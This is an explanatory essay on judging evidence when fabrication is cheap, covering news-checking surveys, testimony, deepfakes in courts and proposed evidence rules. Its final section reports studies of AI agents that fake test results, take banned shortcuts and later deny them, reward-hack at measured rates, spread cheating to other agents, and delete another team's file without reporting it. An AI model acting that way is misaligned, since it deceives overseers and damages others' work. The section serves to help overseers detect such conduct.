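The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, asked people in 48 countries and territories in 2025 what they would do to check something important in online news that they suspected was false. Respondents could choose several answers, and the Reuters Institute reported these shares:

| Where people would check | Share |
|---|---|
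| A news outlet they trust | 38% |
| Official sources, such as government websites | 35% |
| Search engines | 33% |
| Fact-checking websites | 25% |
| Social media or video platforms | 14% |

Another 13% didn't know, according to the Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong*. The share who would turn to news rises from 38% to 43% when it includes people who would look for traditional news outlets through a search engine or social media. The Institute warns that people may overstate how often and how carefully they check.

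In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2025), Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who co-wrote the report, said that people under 35 named trusted news outlets almost exactly as often as older people did, but were also more likely to consult social media, other users' comments and AI chatbots. Education matters more than age. People with little formal education were much less likely to name news outlets, official sources, search engines or fact-checkers, and more likely not to know where to look.

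About half of people in Denmark, Finland and Sweden would check with a news outlet. Fewer would in France, Italy and Spain, where trust in news is lower. In Britain, Germany and Japan, most people on both the left and the right named public broadcasters. Americans tended to name outlets that matched their politics, such as CNN on the left and Fox News on the right.

A source that both sides trust can settle a dispute that two partisan sources cannot. If a British Conservative and a Labour supporter disagree about a video, both may accept the BBC's answer. If an American Republican and a Democrat each check a video with their own side's outlets, both may become more certain without moving any closer to agreement.

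### Trust that follows party

Recent American polls suggest that trust in the media depends heavily on who holds power. The pollster Gallup asks whether people have a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media. In 2025, 8% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats did (Fortune, 2025). A year later, the figures were 22% and 50% (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). The overall figure rose to 33%, and *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the increase mainly to Republicans.

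If the news had just become more accurate, Democrats' trust should have risen too. Bauder, writing for the Associated Press, described a similar rise earlier. The share of Republicans with at least some trust in national news organisations went from 40% to 53% in the six months to March 2025. A researcher at Pew Research Center, which ran the survey, said it was hard to tell how much of the increase came from a Republican administration taking office.

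Party does not fully explain which sources people trust. In *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*, Eddy (2026) found that trust in national and local news had risen since 2025 across both parties and all age groups, while trust in social media had barely changed. Trust in social media still differed by age. Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults under 30 had at least some trust in information from it, compared with 25% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov (2026) found that the outlets Americans trust most and least had changed little over several years, though partisan divides persisted.

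Checking with a friendly outlet is often weak evidence, even if the outlet is fairly careful. Suppose a video embarrasses a senator, and a reader who dislikes her thinks there is a 50% chance it is authentic. The table gives hypothetical rates at which two outlets would report such a video as authentic.

| Outlet | If it is authentic | If it is fabricated | Likelihood ratio | Reader's belief after the report |
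|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports her opponents | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 70% |
| Supports her | 70% | 5% | 14 | 93% |

The outlet that supports the senator would rather not confirm the video, so its confirmation is much stronger evidence. The Pretti family's confirmation of the Minneapolis video was convincing for the same reason. But the reader in the senator example is unlikely to trust the outlet that supports the senator, and may never visit it. Campante and colleagues want to study the effect of party loyalty next.

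### When the known source is wrong or someone imitates it

People who rely on a known source make one large judgement about the source instead of many small ones about each item. A reader who has chosen well will avoid most fakes without examining any. But when a trusted outlet publishes a fake, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake, and they can't discover the error by asking one another. Official sources have the same weakness. The Reuters Institute notes that governments sometimes spread misinformation themselves, and in many countries people consider leading politicians the biggest misinformation threat.

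Doubt about a picture can also damage trust in its publisher. In Adena and colleagues' experiment, when people thought a news photo was AI-generated, their demand for the outlet's newsletter and their opinion of the outlet's quality were about 10 percentage points lower, even if the photo was authentic. However, people who already doubted the outlet may also have been quicker to suspect the photo.

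A newsroom's own checks cannot prevent imitation, because anyone who can generate a convincing picture can also put the newspaper's logo on it. Forgers gain more from doing this when more people rely on the newspaper's name. Suppose that only 0.1% of a careful newspaper's own pictures are fabricated, but 50 of every 1,000 social media posts carrying its logo are imitations with fabricated pictures. A social media picture with the logo then has a 5.1% chance of being fabricated, about 50 times the rate on the newspaper's own website.

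A reader can avoid most of this risk by opening the newspaper's website or app directly and looking for the story there. A provenance record signed by the newspaper would also help, if it survived the upload. But many people see news on social media and video platforms, where imitation is easiest. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 54% of people get news from these platforms, compared with 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. Only 36% of those who use social media for news say they always or often click through to the original source.

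### People who trust no outlet

A warning about fakes makes people who trust no outlet less confident in pictures and leaves them with nothing else to rely on. In the model, such a person thinks every outlet has an α of 1. More noise then makes all news less worth reading, so the sensible response is to read less.

Trends across countries look more like this than like a return to reliable outlets. In 2026, the share of people worried about telling real from fake news online rose 4 points to 62%. Trust in news fell to 37%, the lowest since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015. Use of news organisations' own websites and apps has fallen 12 points since 2020, and the share of people who get news only from social media and video platforms has doubled to 12%. Convenience and changing habits probably explain more of this shift than fakes do, but any extra demand for reliable news has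 been too small to reverse it.

One finding does fit the model. In the five countries where trust in news fell most, it fell much further than trust in any individual outlet. People seem to be losing confidence in news as a whole faster than in the outlets they use.

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, one respondent in five could not place themselves politically, which often indicates distance from politics. Of that group, 29% did not know where they would check a doubtful story, more than twice the share among other respondents. They were also more likely to name only one place to check.

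People can learn from the news without trusting any single outlet, by looking for agreement between outlets that would gain from contradicting each other. If both outlets in the senator example independently checked the video and reported it as authentic, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 33. A reader who was 50% confident that the video was authentic would become 97% confident, without considering either outlet especially honest. But this takes time and some knowledge of each outlet's loyalties, which people who pay little attention to politics are least likely to have.

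Many of them can only ask somebody they know. People with little education were about as likely as anyone else to say they would do this. But even an honest friend is little help in judging whether a video is authentic if the friend has only seen it in the same feed.

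## Testimony, and how courts test recordings

A friend who was at the scene can add to the evidence of a video if listeners can tell whether the friend is honest, but mostly they can't. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 206 papers in which 24,483 people judged whether speakers were lying. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

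With "lie" as the signal, those rates give a sensitivity of about 0.20 and a criterion of about +0.18, which means listeners lean towards belief. A listener's verdict that somebody is lying has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so if 10% of statements are lies, it raises the chance of a lie from 10% to 12%.

### Why people believe what others say

Levine's truth-default theory explains how people get by despite this. People believe what they are told until something triggers doubt, such as a motive to lie, an evasive manner, a story that contradicts known facts or a warning from somebody else. Believing by default works because most statements are honest. If 90% of statements are true, a listener with the average rates above will be right about 60% of the time, while one who believes everything will be right 90% of the time.

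People who catch a lie seldom do so by watching the liar. In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered. Most had learned the truth later, from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and only about 2% had relied solely on how the liar spoke and behaved at the time. Recordings can also expose lies later, which is why Rini thinks they keep testimony honest.

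Critics doubt that people believe by default. Dan Sperber and colleagues argued in 2010 that listeners constantly check what they hear against what they know, with little effort. Someone who voices no doubt may have checked the claim and found nothing wrong with it. The psychologist Chris Street argues that people who lack good clues make an informed guess from the context, and would lean towards judging a statement a lie where they expected lies. Levine can reply that expecting lies is a trigger, so the two theories often predict the same behaviour.

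The two accounts differ more clearly over what happens when fabrication becomes common without anyone announcing it. If people guess from context, they should grow more suspicious as they meet more fakes, but if they believe by default, they should carry on believing. Participants in Groh and colleagues' study became slightly less inclined to say "fake" when most of the speeches were fabricated, which fits the second prediction better. But they were judging recordings, and nobody told them which ones had fooled them.

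The 54% figure comes mostly from experiments in which strangers told lies with little at stake. A detective who knows the facts of a case can ask questions that a liar will struggle to answer, and may do much better.

### When one person can supply many accounts

The default depends on honest people producing most of what others read and hear. A few people already tell a large share of the lies. When Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2010, about 60% said they had told no lies in the previous day, and 5% told about half of all the lies reported.

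Software that writes text can multiply the output of a few dishonest people. Suppose 1,000 people review products and 50 of them are dishonest. If everyone writes one review, 5% are dishonest. If each dishonest person uses AI to write 20, the share rises to 51%, even though the number of dishonest people hasn't changed.

Easy fabrication also makes it harder to tell whether several accounts are independent. If a witness would report an event 60% of the time when it happened and 20% of the time when it did not, the report has a likelihood ratio of 3. A matching report from a second witness with the same rates raises the combined ratio to 9, but only if neither witness relied on the other or on a shared source. A copy of the first account leaves it at 3. The table shows the cases in between for a listener who initially thought the event was 25% likely.

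| Chance that the second account is a copy | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief after both accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 75% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 70% |
| 50% | 4 | 57% |
| 100% | 3 | 50% |

Even a small chance of copying removes much of the second account's value, and the loss grows with the number of accounts. Ten independent witnesses with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would have a combined ratio of about 59,000, but if one person generated all ten accounts from the same story, the combined ratio would still be 3.

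Different wording used to be a modest sign that two accounts came from different people, because rewriting a story ten times took effort. AI can now do it in seconds. Better signs are details that only someone present could know and that a third party can check. If both accounts contain the same mistake, that suggests they came from the same source.

### Suspicion of AI authorship in reviews

Readers can seldom reliably tell who wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to pick out AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In other research, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. But people who use language models for writing every day can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy.

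Dibia studied unprompted suspicion in 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of bestselling books. An AI model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and a second model gave the same score 99% of the time. Overall, 4.4% of the reviews voiced this suspicion. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening books and 1.0% for books on programming languages.

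The highest figure comes from just 13 of 37 reviews, but the contrast is large. Neither of the two other categories of books about AI exceeded 6%, so the suspicion probably didn't arise mainly because reading about AI made people think of AI authorship. The generative AI category had the highest proportion of self-published books, so it may have contained more AI-written ones, though Dibia could not measure how many.

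Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Others cited evidence, such as passages that looked like pasted chatbot replies or an author who did not seem to exist. Dibia treats a book as a stronger case when several reviewers independently cite concrete evidence. But reviewers can read one another's comments, so some of the agreement may be copied. A claim that the author does not exist is more useful because another reader can look the author up.

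Star ratings can hide the problem. The book that drew the most suspicion averaged 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship.

Jakesch and colleagues found that people distrusted AI-written Airbnb profiles only when these were mixed with human-written ones, which researchers call the "Replicant Effect". One plausible reason is that if readers think AI wrote every profile, that belief doesn't help them judge a particular host. In a mixture, using AI may suggest that the host is careless or has something to hide. Amazon also carries both human and AI writing, so an honest author there can lose sales because readers suspect them of using AI, which is hard to disprove.

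### Whether people recognise a cloned voice

A familiar voice used to be good evidence of who was speaking. In 2025 Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, played people real voices and AI clones of them. Listeners judged that a clone and the real voice were the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Participants in a study by Ivory and colleagues did no better.

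Suppose a woman would recognise her son's voice on the phone 95% of the time, and a human impersonator would fool her 5% of the time. A familiar voice then has a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of the caller being her son rather than an impersonator. If a voice clone would fool her 80% of the time, the ratio falls to about 1.2. The listeners at Berkeley were judging strangers, so a mother may do better with her own child, but fear and a bad phone line would make it harder. She would learn far more by hanging up and calling her son's usual number.

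### How a fake can change an honest witness's memory

Fabricated pictures can also distort the testimony of honest witnesses. In 2010 Kimberley Wade, Sarah Green and Robert Nash had 60 students do a gambling task on computers, each beside another person. The researchers later falsely told the students that the other person had cheated. They showed some students a doctored video that appeared to show the cheating, told others only that a video of it existed, and gave the rest no video evidence.

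The researchers then asked each student to sign a witness statement, but only if the student had seen the cheating happen. About half of those who had watched the doctored video eventually signed, compared with about one in ten of those who had only heard about it. Some may have signed to be helpful, without remembering anything, but a court would still have received false eyewitness statements.

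AI has made this kind of material much easier to produce. At the MIT Media Lab, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a set of pictures. Each participant later saw either the same pictures again, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions, and then answered questions about the original pictures. People who saw videos of the edited versions reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals again, and were 1.19 times as confident in them.

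Those participants had little reason to suspect that the second set differed from the first. Someone who remembers both a picture and a later video of it might sensibly answer from the clearer memory, so the experiment doesn't prove that the original memory was lost. Either way, a court would hear a sincere and confident witness describe something that was not in the first picture.

Conversation can have a similar effect. In a 2024 experiment, Samantha Chan and colleagues at the same laboratory had 200 people watch footage of a robbery and then answer questions, some of them misleading. People questioned by a chatbot built on a large language model formed more than three times as many immediate false memories as those in the control condition, and about 1.7 times as many as those who took a written survey. They still held these memories a week later.

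A witness who has watched a fake is no longer independent of it. If a video has a likelihood ratio of 10 and an independent witness has a ratio of 3, together they have a ratio of 30. If the witness's memory came from the video, the combined ratio is still only 10, though a jury may see two matching pieces of evidence. Investigators can avoid this by recording what a witness remembers before showing any footage.

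### How a recording becomes evidence in court

American federal courts usually handle a photograph, video or audio recording in three stages:

1. The party that wants to use the recording, called the proponent, offers support for its authenticity. A witness may say that a video shows what they saw, or identify a voice they know. Technical proof is also possible, such as an expert's account of the camera system or a certificate about how a computer produced the file.
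2. The judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find that the recording is what the proponent says it is. The judge does not need to be personally convinced.
3. If the judge admits the recording, the other side can still attack it, and the jury decides whether it is authentic and how much weight it deserves.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, calls the judge's test a low standard. That standard made sense when fakes were rare and expensive, because juries could deal with the few doubtful items.

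Courts use recordings to check witnesses and witnesses to vouch for recordings, which may seem circular. The procedure works well when the two are independent, as when a bystander's memory matches footage the bystander has never seen, but less well when the witness knows about the event only from the recording.

An Iowa case shows how far a witness's recognition alone can support a recording. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, describes *State v. Amyda*, in which a woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the video and could not trace the file's history.

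The defendant argued that nobody who had witnessed the abuse or operated the camera had vouched for the recording, and that AI could have fabricated it. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2026. It ruled that the woman's detailed testimony was enough for a jury to find the video authentic, and noted that the defence had produced no evidence that anyone had manipulated it.

These details, like the facial match in the Pretti video, are better evidence of who the video shows than of how it was made. They do limit the possible forgers to people who had seen the bedroom, the clothing and the hand, or had pictures of them, and the defence suggested no such person.

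Tan and colleagues mention a California court that rejected AI-generated video testimony from a supposed witness and penalised those who submitted it. The case was *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County. In 2025 Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's voice was flat, her face was blurred and her expressions repeated every few seconds. The judge concluded that the video was a deepfake and threw out the plaintiffs' case.

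Losing a whole lawsuit is a much heavier penalty than anonymous users face for posting a fake online. Such penalties should keep the base rate of fabricated evidence lower in court than on social media. But they deter people only if they expect to be caught, and the judge caught this fake through flaws that better software no longer leaves.

### How often judges meet the problem

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) contains a January 2026 survey of federal judges. Of the 931 who responded, 15 said that someone in their courtroom had challenged a photo, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten of the 15 had seen it happen once.

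These numbers count challenges, so they may include false challenges and they miss fakes that nobody challenged. One judge described an informant who gave the government fabricated audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The court record of that person's case contains no ruling on authenticity, and prosecutors had the case dismissed without explaining why. The facts emerged in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established whether the informant used AI.

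Judges also disagree about whether a challenger must give a reason or some evidence before they look further. Among those with some experience of deepfake challenges, eight had required this and nine had not. Of the judges who had never faced a challenge, 82% said they would require it. Of those who described the requirement, 42% wanted minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement about the dispute, and 35% would accept a reasoned argument.

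### Two proposed federal rules

The committee has drafted one rule for evidence that openly comes from AI and another for suspected deepfakes.

| | Rule 707 | Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | AI output that amounts to an expert opinion, offered without an expert witness | Items that the other side says generative AI fabricated |
| What the proponent must show | That the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied | That the item is more likely than not authentic, once the challenger has produced evidence of fabrication |
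| Position in late 2026 | Revised after public comment, not adopted | Working draft, not published for comment |

Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives an example of evidence under Rule 707: an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The rule's revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system produced its answer. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as independent tests showing a low error rate. Under the explanatory note, a court should usually exclude the output if nobody can explain the process, though an expert could overcome this with studies of the system's accuracy.

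Under Rule 901(c), a person who challenges a recording would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI had fabricated it. Calling it a deepfake without evidence would fail, as it did in Iowa. If the challenger did present enough evidence, the party offering the recording would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Under the present test, the judge asks only whether a jury could find it authentic.

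At the second step, a witness who recognises the recording would not usually be enough. The committee reasons that a person with knowledge of the events may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a real recording. The experiments on false memories support this.

Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge. As Brinsa lists them, they are:

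- missing or odd metadata, the information a device stores about a file;
- inconsistent timestamps;
- unexplained edits or signs of compression;
- a copy offered without the original file;
- gaps in the record of who held the file;
- faults in the sound or its synchronisation;
- the proponent's known use of generative AI tools;
- independent evidence that contradicts the recording.

Some signs of fabrication are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose 2% of the recordings offered in a certain kind of case are fabricated. If metadata is missing from 90% of the fakes and 50% of the authentic recordings, its absence raises the chance of fabrication from 2% to only 3.5%. Travel records that put the person in another country at the time might be 100 times as likely to exist if the recording is fake, which would raise the chance from 2% to 67%.

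At that base rate, a challenger would need evidence with a combined ratio of about 49 to make fabrication as likely as not. Judges are unlikely to calculate this, and the draft does not require them to. But the calculation shows why the first step could be hard for an innocent defendant who cannot afford a forensic expert and has no access to the original device.

### Whether judges or jurors should decide

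*The Authentication Illusion* gives little support to relying on people to tell authentic evidence from fabricated. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, classified 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts. They did slightly worse than chance overall, and legal training made no difference. They were too quick to accept synthetic images and audio and to dismiss authentic video and text. They were most confident about the type of material they judged worst.

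Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make challenges easier than the committee's draft does. Once a challenger gave a specific reason to believe AI had generated or materially altered an item, the party offering it would have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. Courts would routinely consider software checks, provenance records, expert help and the history of who held the file, but treat none of them as decisive.

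In *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0*, Delfino (2025) revisits a 2023 proposal to give judges a larger role by having them decide every question about whether audiovisual evidence is admissible. Judges seem no better than other people at spotting fakes, so the case for the proposal has to rest on their other advantages. They can settle a dispute before the trial starts, order disclosure of the original file, and consider material that the rules would keep from a jury. Jurors may also find it hard to disregard a vivid fake once they have watched it, as the deepfake-warning experiments suggest.

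To measure how jurors respond when a lawyer calls a video a deepfake, researchers would need to run a mock trial and randomly vary both whether the lawyer makes that claim and whether the video is authentic. Detection tests don't measure this response. As with politicians' denials, the claim would help jurors only if it made them doubt fabricated videos more than authentic ones. The mock jurors should also deliberate in groups, because one person's doubt could either correct the others or spread to them.

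Courts already limit attempts to raise general doubts about evidence. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In 2021 a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for a defendant whose lawyer had claimed, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

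How much to trust a recording depends partly on how common fakes are, so excluding all evidence on that question would keep relevant information from jurors. But a demonstration that faking is easy shows jurors what a forger could do, and very little about how often people risk using fakes in court. Jurors might well replace a base rate of 2% with one they had picked up from social media.

Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, reports that new guidance similarly advises Canadian judges neither to accept a deepfake claim just because the technology exists nor to brush it aside. In one cited case, *R. v. Medow*, an Ontario court acknowledged that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated.

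### Where the American proposals stand

The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, and in May 2026 it decided not to advance the revised version until technical experts had examined it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee also saw no present need for Rule 901(c), because judges had reported few challenges. It planned to keep a finished text ready in case that changed.

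Experts addressed the committee in Boston on 15 October. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images in the future, and Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules. For now, a federal judge who faces a suspected deepfake applies the existing low threshold for admitting evidence and leaves the jury to decide whether it is genuine.

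## How people check evidence that AI systems produce

An overseer is anyone responsible for accepting or rejecting work or evidence that an AI system produced, such as an engineer who approves AI-written code or a manager who acts on an AI-written market report. In court, each side can question the other's witnesses and ask for original files, but an overseer often has only the AI system's own account of its work.

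Much of this work now comes from agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same agent usually does the work and writes the summary, the log, the list of sources and the statement that every test passed. Its report is fabricated if it describes tests that never ran or results that never appeared, but a report that describes what happened is authentic even if the agent drew the wrong conclusion.

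An agent can write a convincing account of work it skipped as easily as an account of work it did. Suppose agents hand in a tidy, confident report 99% of the time after doing the work and 95% of the time after skipping it. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 99/95, or about 1.04, so it is almost worthless as evidence that the agent did the work.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a test of four AI models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. Because the model submitted work whether or not it had succeeded, a submission was no evidence of success (a likelihood ratio of 1). Many of the failures may have been mistakes rather than fabrications, but an overseer who relied on submissions could not have detected either.

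Asking the agent whether it fabricated evidence is not much better. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five took banned shortcuts. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, when testers asked the models about the shortcuts afterwards, they called them wrong less than half the time. Suppose that 8% of reports are fabricated, and agents admit half of their fabrications and never confess falsely. A confession would prove fabrication, but a denial would lower its probability only from 8% to about 4%.

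### What carries over from photos and recordings

Base rates, likelihood ratios, and the distinction between sensitivity and criterion apply to any kind of evidence. Some experimental findings plausibly apply to evidence from AI systems too. People who judged political speeches without feedback did not become more suspicious when most of the speeches were fake, and an overseer who never learns which reports were fabricated also lacks feedback. AI models that judged evidence photos tended to make the same mistakes as one another, and they may do the same when they judge reports.

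Other findings apply only by analogy. Untrained people caught 65% of fabricated evidence photos, but an engineer checking test reports might catch a very different share of fabrications, because the engineer can rerun the test and someone judging a photo of a car accident can't repeat the accident. An overseer who hopes the work is sound because a deadline is close loosely resembles a partisan, but experiments on partisans do not measure the effect of deadlines. An "AI-generated" label doesn't help when an AI system wrote everything, because every item would carry the same label.

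### Explanations, sources and acceptance

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what makes people accept an AI system's answers. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions with help from an imaginary system called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers and made half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

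The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column is the rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
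| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone improved calibration by leading people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But when people saw both sources and an explanation, they accepted 77% of the wrong answers, nearly as many as when they saw neither.

The ratios are all close to 1 partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the ratios themselves.

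Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some who did found pages that contradicted Theta, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer for this reason. They could do this because the links were real and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Much of the benefit would be lost if an agent invented its citations or chose only pages that supported its answer. When Theta was wrong, sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

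Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants went along with 70% of the self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the consistent wrong ones.

### Reviewers who see more AI work

People who review AI work every day may change how they review it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents proposed to public software projects in 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

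| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for revisions | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. The agents' proposed changes stayed about the same size, so smaller changes do not explain why reviewers approved more of them.

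Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers got into the habit of inspecting code less carefully after many uneventful approvals. They rely especially on the drop in comments, because they think reviewers with good reasons to trust the agents would still inspect the code as closely. But reviewers would also have less to comment on if the code had improved. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure code quality. The data therefore show that reviewers accepted more and objected less, but not that they made more mistakes.

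Interviews support the idea that some review is shallow. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, asked ten software practitioners how they check the plans that agents write before changing code. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or passed through the review, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Some of the quick reviews were a sensible use of time. For example, another practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line.

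People who are required to approve an AI system's output may still not check it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026), 63 people spent about 15 minutes using a tool that drafts scientific literature reviews and stops for approval at key stages. When asked afterwards how much they trusted AI summaries without additional human checking, 35% answered 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who expected the tool to save them more time tended to report more trust. The study did not measure whether anyone approved a faulty summary.

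People may not notice that their checking has become worse. Felder and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote code with an AI assistant produced more security flaws, yet rated their code as more secure.

### How often agents cheat

How closely an overseer should check a system's evidence depends on how often the system fabricates it. The closest available figures are for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies an automatic check or scoring rule without properly doing the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, compares 20 models on 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's results with the highest rate, which comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

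| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

An overseer who trusted all five equally would trust some of them far too much or far too little. But cheating includes more than fabricating evidence. Faisal describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in shared storage. The agent crossed a boundary without faking any evidence when it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

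User complaints also suggest that faked evidence is a small part of how AI agents misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents, sorted into categories by an AI model. Of these, 2.4% involved faked metrics and 1.2% involved tampering with tests, while 43% involved agents doing more than users wanted. The true share of fabrications could be higher, because users can't report the ones they don't notice.

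Checks on test results can also miss cheating. The AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating and describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards institute, had people confirm every successful cheat it reported, which removes false alarms but does not find cheats that its software overlooked.

Cheating rates also depend on the task and on how easy it is to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A published rate is a reasonable first estimate, but an overseer with harder tasks or looser controls should expect a higher one.

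Cheating can also spread among agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

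Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it cheated. An overseer who finds a cheat should therefore consider removing it from the agents' shared record instead of only marking it as rejected.

### Re-running a random sample

An overseer can avoid judging how a report looks by repeating some of the work. Choosing the reports at random, after the agents have submitted them, prevents agents from taking more care with the ones that she will check. If a share *b* of reports is fabricated and a re-run exposes a share *r* of those, the chance that *n* re-runs expose at least one is

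1 − (1 − b × r)ⁿ

If 5% of reports are fabricated and a re-run catches 95% of those, each re-run has a 4.75% chance of exposing a fabrication. Sixty re-runs then have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. If only 0.8% are fabricated, an overseer needs about 393 re-runs to have the same chance.

Sixty clean re-runs are good evidence that fewer than about 5% of the reports are fabricated, but they don't show that all the reports are authentic. If 1% were fabricated, all 60 re-runs would still come back clean about 55% of the time.

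A failed re-run does not prove that a report was fabricated, because some authentic results are hard to repeat. Suppose 5% of authentic reports fail when re-run. If 5% of all reports are fabricated, a report that fails has only a 50% chance of being fabricated. If 0.8% are fabricated, the chance is 13%. The overseer should therefore treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

Good records reduce false alarms. Many AI programs use random numbers, so repeating a run exactly requires the "seed" that determined them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but had released the seeds or detailed records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

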